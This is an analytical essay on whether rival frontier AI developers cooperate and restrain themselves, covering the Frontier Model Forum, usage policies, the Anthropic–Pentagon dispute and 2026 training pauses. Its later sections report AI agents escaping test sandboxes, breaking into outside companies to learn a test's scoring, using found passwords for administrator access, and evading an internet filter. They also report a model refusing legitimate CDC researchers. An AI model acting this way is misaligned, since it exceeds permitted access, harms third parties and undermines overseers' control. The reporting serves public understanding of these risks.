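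Anthropic and the White House then reportedly began to develop common benchmarks for jailbreaks, based on how far they bypass safeguards, what capabilities they expose and what harm could follow. A similar scale would help the Forum's members, because without one, a member cannot easily tell whether a warning from another requires a fix this week or can wait for the next release.

### The agent incidents of summer 2026

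By the end of September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had confirmed that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped from test environments. In some cases the agents reached live systems, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). An OpenAI agent gained access to a portal for Australian health statistics in June, but the prime minister did not disclose this until 23 September.

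All four companies belong to the Forum, and its agreement seems to cover such events, since it lists model autonomy among the capabilities of concern. The Forum's guidance also recommends voluntary channels for near misses and early signs of trouble. A prompt warning about the Australian case could have led other members to check their test environments.

There is no public evidence that the Frontier Model Forum took part in handling the incidents. On 10 September, the newest item on its news list was still its progress update from February. Members may have warned each other in confidence, so the lack of public evidence does not show that the channel failed, but it also means that nobody can credit the Forum with containing the incidents, which were the most serious test of its purpose so far.

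Some members did sign public appeals, which is much easier than telling a competitor that their own agents have escaped. Washenko (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies publish open letter* that the two companies joined dozens of others on 27 August in calling for collective action on cyber defence.

### Technical standards and child protection

Rivals cooperate more openly on technical standards. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way for AI models to connect to outside tools and data such as calendars, databases and code. Connecting five models to 200 tools would otherwise take 1,000 connectors, one for each pair, but with the protocol it takes 205, one for each model and each tool.

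OpenAI adopted its rival Anthropic's protocol in March 2025, and Google announced support for it the following month. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a standard format for giving instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block contributed its own agent.

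This is a real case of reciprocity, and Anthropic gave up control of a standard that its competitors had come to rely on. But it hardly raises Hobbes's problem. Developers need to agree on a standard, but once most tools use it, a developer that breaks away mainly hurts itself, so nobody has to force them to keep using it.

Agreement is even easier when a public authority has written the standard. On 2 December 2026, eight companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, urged a faster move to US government standards for encryption that should withstand quantum computers. OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* is two sentences long and sets no deadline for the companies. The statement followed Anthropic's release of papers that slightly lowered the company's long-term confidence in the mathematics behind two of those standards. Anthropic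 had shown drafts to outside experts before publishing them, according to ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026).

Bodies that combat child sexual abuse material resemble the Forum more closely because they also pass on warnings. They give companies access to lists of hashes, digital fingerprints that let them identify known images without exchanging the images themselves. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, runs Lantern, a programme through which online platforms alert each other to accounts that appear to be involved in abuse. In April 2024, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that adopted common principles drawn up by the child-protection charity Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human.

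These bodies have two advantages over the Forum. The material is illegal, and American law requires online services to report it to a national clearing house when they become aware of it, so the law supports their cooperation. A hash is also quick to check, while a new jailbreak may take days to understand. Despite these differences, the Tech Coalition publishes yearly figures on the signals that companies share through Lantern and the accounts they act against, so keeping methods secret evidently does not prevent a group from publishing counts.

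| | Frontier Model Forum | Agentic AI Foundation | Child-protection bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies share | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Protocols and software | Hashes and warnings about accounts |
| What outsiders can check | General descriptions | The full standards and code | Yearly totals, but not individual warnings |
| Main reason to take part | Hope of similar warnings in return | Products that work together | Legal duties and a common aim |

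### Commitments among Chinese developers

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu AI, signed a set of AI safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do and support safety research.

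These promises resemble the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and others made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu AI signed both. The Chinese commitments are voluntary, but the alliance has close ties to a research institute under the industry ministry, so a company may have found it awkward to refuse. This makes them weaker evidence of trust among the signatories than a pact the companies made on their own would be. They also cover only each company's own conduct and do not set up a channel for warnings like the Forum's.

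No public record shows an American and a Chinese developer exchanging confidential threat information. The Frontier Model Forum's channel for sharing it excludes all Chinese developers. Chinese companies can read published safety research, and Alibaba and Baidu have adopted the Model Context Protocol, but the research and the protocol are open to everyone.

American law may discourage private warnings too. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and export controls would matter most for anything sent to China. In his testimony, he also described China as a threat, citing state-linked hackers and the copying of American models. Not sharing warnings with China leaves a gap in both sides' defences, because a jailbreak that helps someone make a weapon is equally dangerous in a Chinese model and an American one.

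### Members who write their own rules

Critics of industry bodies object that companies should not set the standards by which others judge them. The Forum is open to this objection because its members hold every seat on its board, and its guidance on safety frameworks describes practices that those same companies choose whether to follow. Meserole points out that the Forum has a policy against lobbying, but its recommendations on incident reporting concern laws that would bind its members.

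The Forum has nonetheless published useful technical reports on how to assess dangerous capabilities and how outsiders should examine a developer's work. In May 2025 it described an emerging agreement among its members on the threshold at which a model's biological abilities call for further tests or stronger safeguards. Regulators and journalists can hold the companies to such a threshold.

The best example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio developed with money from the AI Safety Fund. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virus research, and many include laboratory photographs. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported results on it, and so has xAI, which is not a Forum member. A high score is a reason for expensive safeguards, unlike a high score on SimpleQA. Developers have therefore adopted a common test that can make their products look more dangerous,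 though each still decides how to respond to its own results.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced safety work with Anthropic and Google that includes a standards body with a wider role than the Forum's, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to a report in The Information cited in Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies do not appear to have launched it by December 2026.

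The three developers modelled the plan on FINRA, the industry-run body that regulates American stockbrokers. American brokers that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business. A federal agency supervises FINRA. The developers had wanted federal oversight too, according to Stan, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. They went ahead without it and have not explained what would happen to a member that broke the rules. If an expelled developer lost only its membership, the new authority would have little more power over it than the Forum has.

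Some of the same companies have also made promises to governments. In November 2026, ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, which commits them to give early warnings and allow some independent testing. Google and Meta did not sign. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

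Governments have begun to plan for compulsory reporting instead. Australia judged the disclosure of the OpenAI incident inadequate and announced on 10 November 2026 that it would require frontier developers to report incidents rapidly, with significant penalties for failing to comply. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the official review of the incident also recommended exploring legal protection for companies that report near misses and vulnerabilities. Such protection would address the Forum's best argument, that fear of punishment keeps companies quiet, while compulsory reporting would mean that companies no longer decide whether a serious incident stays secret.

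## Shared limits on how models may be used

Each developer also has a usage policy that limits what customers may do with its models, which it can enforce by refusing requests or closing accounts. A limit is a form of restraint when it turns away paying customers, because a rival with a looser policy can serve them instead.

### Where the policies agree

The general policies that five American developers had published by the end of 2025 agree on sexual material involving children and on biological and chemical weapons. They differ on mass surveillance and on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Meta's entries below come from the policy for its Llama models.

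| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual material involving children | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Banned by name | Banned by name | Covered by a general ban on dangerous and illegal activity | Banned by name | Banned by name |
| Autonomous weapons | Covered by a ban on developing or using weapons | Covered by a ban on designing weapons | No specific ban since February 2025 | Covered by a ban on military use, with exceptions for the US government and some allies | No specific ban |
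| Mass surveillance | Some forms banned, such as face databases built without consent | Tracking people without consent banned | Tracking people without consent banned | Collecting sensitive data without the legal right banned | General ban on violating privacy |

Governments can negotiate different terms. Anthropic's public policy forbids weapons design, but RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that the company allowed the US defence department to use Claude for weapons development.

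Developers may ban the same uses only because the law requires it or the public demands it of each firm separately, so matching bans do not show that the firms rely on one another. A shared limit is a norm only if each firm expects its rivals to comply and objects when they do not.

The ban on sexual material involving children is mostly of this second kind. Producing it is a serious crime in most countries, so a developer would ban it even if no rival did. In January 2026, users of the social network X used xAI's Grok to undress people in photographs, including some minors. Regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations, and xAI restricted the feature. The pressure came mainly from governments and campaigners, not from other developers, although several of those developers belong to industry bodies that combat such material.

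Developers come closer to a shared norm on biological weapons. American law makes it a crime to develop one, but does not stop a company from answering most questions about dangerous microbes. Developers refuse many of these questions anyway, which somewhat hinders customers in medicine and research. In February 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also criticized a rival, saying in an interview that DeepSeek's model was the worst his company had tested at withholding rare information about biological weapons. He added that he did not think the model was dangerous yet.

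Amodei had a stake in this complaint, since he was criticising a competitor while arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China. It still fits the definition, because he treated DeepSeek's laxity as a failure to meet a standard that applied to everyone. Biological weapons are therefore the only one of the four uses that arguably passes the stricter test. Chemical weapons may belong with them, but there is less evidence of rivals objecting.

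Frontier AI developers had no common rule on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, though some claimed to share one in February 2026, when the US government tried to make Anthropic give up its limits on both.

### What Anthropic and the defence department demanded

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. Anthropic gave these customers looser terms than the public, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department did not at first treat these prohibitions as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company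 a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but not the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so the demand applied to Anthropic's rivals too.

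Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons without human supervision, since a mistake could kill people. It objected to surveillance partly because it considered lawfulness too weak a standard. Agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone. Amodei told the department that the law had not been written for this use of AI.

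The department replied that military decisions belong to the government and that no supplier should hold a veto over them. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the department would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. A commander might reasonably refuse to depend on such a call. But the department could have solved this by choosing another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

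The two sides also disagree about an overseas operation in January, which media reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation while speaking to a contractor. The California court found it undisputed that Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

### The government's sanction

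On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

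Hegseth also said the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, which made the conduct of Anthropic's competitors part of his bargaining position.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it up to six months. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as answering customers' emails.

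Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, under two laws. Officials normally reserve this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries, as Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) points out. But the department kept negotiating, and on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to an agreement.

The refusal was expensive for Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it, and one partner switched from Claude to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated in a lawsuit that the full sanctions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The estimate was the company's own, but the government did not rebut it.

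### Two courts, two results

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because each of the two laws had its own route of appeal. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the sanctions on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so.

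Her ruling undercut much of the department's technical case. The department had warned that Anthropic could switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the department had installed it, and the government produced no evidence that it could.

The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a conflict.

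On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law at issue, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to disrupt its function. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic does this whenever it trains Claude to refuse a task, though he accepted that it does so "with noble intentions". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as requiring malicious intent, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

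The two courts also interpreted similar evidence very differently. The D.C. Circuit relied partly on an episode in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and treated the refusals as a sign that Claude might fail in an emergency. Judge Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit's concern is reasonable, but it would apply to any model trained by its developer to refuse dangerous requests, which includes every leading American model.

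Both rulings remain in force. Judge Lin's injunction blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, but the department may still exclude Anthropic from its own contracts, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

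Michael said on television on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and complained that its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. Those limits resemble Anthropic's public policy more than the terms it had offered the department. Freedom Bunker also cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed.

### OpenAI's contract

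OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff on 26 February that the company shared Anthropic's limits. On the evening of 27 February, hours after the government cut Anthropic off, he announced an agreement to supply OpenAI's models to the department's classified networks.

OpenAI listed three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two sound the same as Anthropic's, but the contract language OpenAI published allowed all lawful purposes. It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy required human control. The department's policy calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons, and the department can change that policy on its own.

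The first version's surveillance terms mostly restated existing law. Critics, including some OpenAI employees, objected, and Altman conceded that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI and the department amended the contract within days. The new text forbids intentional use of the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance based on personal data that the government buys. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a further agreement to use the models. The amended contract came fairly close to what Anthropic had wanted on surveillance, but not on weapons.

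OpenAI argued that it could protect its limits better than Anthropic could, because it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety filters and keep security-cleared staff involved. The argument is a serious one, because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limits for the department were purely contractual and that the company could not see how the department used Claude. A clause that the supplier cannot monitor may prevent less than a weaker clause backed by filters. But outsiders cannot inspect filters on a classified network, so the public has to take OpenAI's word that they work.

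In an internal memo of 27 February, which The Information later published, Amodei called the safety measures in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the department had said about it as lies. He later apologised for the memo's tone. His anger suggests he expected OpenAI to hold to the same limits, which is one sign of a norm. However, OpenAI had not agreed to refuse contracts without them.

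### Staff, Microsoft and Google

Employees of rival companies went further than their employers. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging both companies to refuse the department's demands on surveillance and autonomous killing. The signatories argued that the department was exploiting each company's fear that the other would give in, a tactic that could work only while neither knew where the other stood. They tried to reduce that fear by making their own position known, but they could not commit their companies.

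Employees of both companies also filed briefs supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. Thirty-eight people signed the California brief, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. They warned that the sanctions would discourage experts from speaking openly about the dangers of AI. Signing was a modest personal risk because their employers were seeking business from the same department.

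Microsoft filed its own brief in California in March, supporting Anthropic's request to suspend the sanctions. This is the clearest support from another large AI company, and Microsoft has large defence contracts to lose. Microsoft also had a self-interest in filing. It had agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and sold Claude to its customers, and a broad ban would have forced it to separate Anthropic's technology from its military products.

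Google also owns a stake in Anthropic and sells Claude through its cloud business. Like Microsoft and Amazon, it continued to offer Claude for work unrelated to defence, but it did not file its own brief in the D.C. Circuit. Neither did any other rival developer, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket, which lists filings up to late August. TechNet (2026) and three other trade associations supported Anthropic there, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon. In California, trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. A company can defend its own interests through a trade association without endorsing Anthropic's limits or putting its name to a lawsuit against the government.

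Other developers accepted the department's terms. xAI had agreed to allow all lawful uses of its models on classified systems before the ultimatum expired. In April, The Information reported that Google had signed a classified agreement for any lawful government purpose. Under the reported terms, the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google had no right to veto lawful operations. More than 600 Google employees had asked the company to refuse such work. On 1 May the department announced agreements for its classified networks with companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

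### How developers opened their policies to military work

Most developers had begun to relax their limits well before the dispute. In January 2024, OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy. It kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people, and said it wanted to allow national security work such as cyber defence. By the end of that year it had agreed to work with Anduril, an arms manufacturer, on drone defence systems.

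Meta opened its Llama models to American national security agencies and their contractors in November 2024. It argued that the United States and its allies would benefit if American open models became the global standard before Chinese ones did. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an older Llama model. Meta's ban on military use had not stopped them, which weakened the case for keeping a ban that in practice restricted only the customers who complied with it.

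Google made the sharpest reversal. In 2018, thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build weapons, or surveillance technology that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025, it replaced both promises with a general commitment to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead its development. They said companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together to support national security.

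Hobbes requires a new fact to justify dropping a promise, and competition alone was not new, since Google already had competitors when it made its pledge. Google could fairly reply that circumstances had changed, because in 2018 it was giving up one drone contract, while by 2025 it believed that AI would affect the balance of power between states. But that better explains a decision to do some military work than the deletion of the whole list, since Google could have kept a narrow ban on weapons that kill without human control.

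Anthropic had moved in the same direction, granting exceptions to government customers in 2024 and dropping most of its remaining restrictions in talks with the department. Like its competitors, it accepted military work, but it refused two uses. It did so after those competitors had spent two years making themselves more available to the department.

### Solidarity and opportunism

One argument that rivals acted in solidarity is that they spoke up when it was risky. OpenAI publicly opposed the supply chain designation and asked the department to offer OpenAI's terms to every developer. Altman said he had signed partly to calm the conflict. Microsoft backed Anthropic in court against one of its largest customers. OpenAI's amended contract also shows that the limit on surveillance had some force, because OpenAI could have kept the version it had already signed if it cared only about revenue.

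However, OpenAI signed when its signature was most useful to the department. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he could turn to other vendors, and OpenAI proved him right within hours. If OpenAI wanted the department to offer Anthropic the same terms, it could have made that a condition of signing, when it had the most leverage. Instead, it asked the department to do so, and the designation went ahead. Google and xAI also accepted broad terms, and no major competitor is known to have made Anthropic's return a condition of taking classified work.

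A joint refusal would have been difficult because competitors who agree not to sell to a customer may break competition law, and each could have faced the same sanction as Anthropic. But OpenAI could have waited a week without an agreement with anyone.

Both readings are partly right. Rivals supported Anthropic in statements and court papers, at fairly little risk to any of them except perhaps Microsoft, but they also took the business it had lost. The opportunism deserves more weight because the contracts affected Anthropic's position far more than the statements did. Anthropic's own refusal counts as costly restraint, since it knew of the threat three days before the deadline. The refusal also won it admirers, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart that weekend, but nobody could have counted on that to make up for billions in lost sales.

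The episode also fits Hobbes poorly, because the common power punished the party that held back and rewarded its competitors for stepping in. The rivals' failure to reciprocate is therefore weaker evidence of how they would behave if left alone. Google's decision to drop its weapons pledge in 2025 is better evidence, because no government had threatened to blacklist the company.

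## Releases withheld and training paused

Anthropic lost contracts by refusing two military uses, but the refusal did not slow its model development. Developers have also withheld finished models and postponed training runs, which risks their position among rivals. A company can take these steps without anyone else's agreement. Hobbes would see such a company as the party that performs first, with no assurance that others will follow.

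The reason for a pause matters as much as its length. A company whose AI agents have just broken into someone else's computers has to stop and repair its systems, whatever it thinks of its rivals. A precautionary pause before anything has gone wrong is much better evidence of restraint. The pauses of 2026 include both kinds, and some that are hard to classify.

### The first Claude

Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and decided not to release it. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei wanted more safety testing and hoped to avoid triggering a race to build bigger systems. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Amodei later told the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay lasted about six months and had real commercial consequences. TIME estimates that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of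 dollars.

The delay shows that Anthropic was willing to give something up, but it shows very little about OpenAI. OpenAI had promised nothing, neither account suggests that it knew Anthropic was waiting, and rivals can only respond to restraint they know about. So although Anthropic held back and a rival took the market, the case only superficially resembles what Hobbes warned of. In 2026, by contrast, the main decisions became public while rivals could still respond.

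### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. The reason was the model's performance in cybersecurity tests, which AI Central's *The Zero-Day Monster* describes. Anthropic put the model in isolated containers with the code of real open-source programs and prompted it to look for weaknesses. The model found thousands of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had almost never built a working attack on the same tasks.

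Anthropic limited access to the model to 12 partner organisations and about 40 other groups that maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. This gave defenders a chance to repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Despite these limits, an unauthorised group got into the model on the first day, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public on 9 June.

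*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's October reply to a critic from the advocacy group Encode AI. He said that Anthropic had had models of this class since February but waited until June for stronger cyber safeguards, and that by waiting it "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

The lead was probably real, at least in programming. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* reproduces Anthropic's published scores. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Mythos scored 77.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 57.7%. The gap was much smaller on a mathematics olympiad, at 97.6% to 95.2%. Anthropic measured these scores itself, but Google and Microsoft were among the partners with access, so two competitors could have noticed any exaggeration. The evidence for the February date is Amodei's own statement.

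Four months is longer than any model since GPT-4 has led Epoch's index. But Anthropic kept using Mythos during that time. Its staff had access to the model in May while the company prepared it for the market, according to Mint's *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem*. A developer that keeps its best model to itself loses sales and publicity, but it can still use the model to write code and help build the next one. Anthropic therefore gave up part of a commercial lead, but much less of its research lead.

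Anthropic may also have had other reasons to wait. According to a Bloomberg article relayed in iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, Mythos was large and expensive to run, and Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand for its existing products. Limiting access also made it harder for Chinese companies to copy the model through distillation. R&D World adds that Claude's website was available only 98.73% of the time over the previous 90 days, or about 27 hours of downtime. If Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve Mythos widely, it gave up less by withholding the model.

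A shortage could explain a high price or a waiting list, but it explains less well why Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits and chose groups that maintain critical software. Anthropic probably had both motives, so Amodei's estimate of the sacrifice is better read as an upper limit.

### Pauses after the summer breaches

The pauses of August 2026 followed an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose platform lets developers share models and data. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the company's systems. OpenAI announced this on 21 July and said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had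 joined the attack. The attack's main aim seemed to be learning how the test's scoring system worked.

OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it said it had stopped this training for two weeks on models close to deployment. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship, to selected customers on 3 September, so the pause did not hold up the model for long.

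No regulator ordered OpenAI's August pause, but a company that cared only about its own profits might well have paused too. OpenAI had to find out why its agents had attacked another company before it trained more of them in similar ways. Continuing would have risked another attack, along with lawsuits and the loss of customers.

Other developers then found similar failures. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta disclosed a breach by its Muse model on 5 August. Google acknowledged on 18 September that Gemini had got into three companies in May, but only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

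Anthropic later described four such cases in its prospectus, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that an error during tests with an outside partner had left the models connected to the internet. One model was working on an impossible task when it found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system. It then changed settings and accessed someone's personal data.

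Anthropic suspended certain cybersecurity evaluations before release and paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises. Its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a pause of several weeks. Other work continued, and Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September.

Of the two measures, only pausing a training environment clearly counts as restraint, because it can leave a model less capable, which hurts the company. Suspending a safety evaluation stops a dangerous test, but it also removes a step before release and leaves the company knowing less about the model it is about to sell.

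OpenAI paused work again in September, this time much more broadly. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access on 20 September and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI ended that run. By 25 September, it had said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stop running them with tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the decision to the discovery that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

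This pause went further than Anthropic's decision on Mythos in one respect, because it covered OpenAI's own use of its best models with tools. But OpenAI was responding to failures that had already happened, and its own account is the only public evidence of when the work stopped and restarted. A commenter quoted below the LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) guessed that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by around six weeks that autumn.

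### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits during internal tests.

This case falls between a forced pause and a precautionary one. GPT-6.1 is not known to have harmed anyone outside OpenAI, and the company could have released it with a warning. But an agent that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. A business that asks it to tidy a database does not want it to change the passwords, so OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to fix the fault even without rivals.

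The decision came at an awkward time for OpenAI, which went roughly a month longer than planned without a new flagship, until GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Mowshowitz judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic again clearly had the best product and would keep that position at least until OpenAI's 6.2 models appeared. Anthropic had launched Opus 5.5 before the shelving became public, so it had not rushed the model out to exploit the delay.

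### Anthropic's precautions of November 2026

Anthropic gave precautionary reasons for its next decisions. In February it had dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, but on 30 November Amodei announced several limits that applied whether or not rivals adopted them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he presented them as first steps towards rules he wanted Congress to impose on every frontier developer.

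| | Next model's pretraining | New frontier models | Use of new models in AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Start moved from November 2026 to January 2027 | No general release for now | No work on making future models more capable |
| Length | At least six weeks | Until Anthropic is better at detecting misuse | 14 days after training |
| What continues | Smaller-scale training work | Sales of existing models, including Fable 5.2 | Research on safety, alignment and security |
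| Who decides when it ends | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, which calls the rule an experiment |

Anthropic postponed a run of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Some headlines said the company had halted pretraining, but the run had not begun. Amodei explained that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights than it had at the time. He wrote that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he was prepared to extend the delay.

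Anthropic used the time to move staff and strengthen its systems. It had already moved dozens of technical employees from improving capabilities to alignment and security, and more than 100 others were to follow. It also reported fixing more than 18,000 security issues and setting up isolated computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Transferring researchers is a sacrifice for a company that competes hard to hire them, and it would be harder to fake than a calendar date because the researchers would know whether they had been moved.

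The delay was a precaution as far as the next model was concerned, but Anthropic already had plenty of evidence, from the breaches and from outside testing, that its existing methods needed work. Freedom Bunker reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 test runs in late July, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a typical lead is three months, the delay uses up half of it. He acknowledged in a footnote, reported by Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, that smaller-scale work would recover some of the lost time, but not most of it. The delay saves little money because Anthropic cannot cancel most of its cloud computing contracts, though it can use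 the capacity for customers or other research in the meantime.

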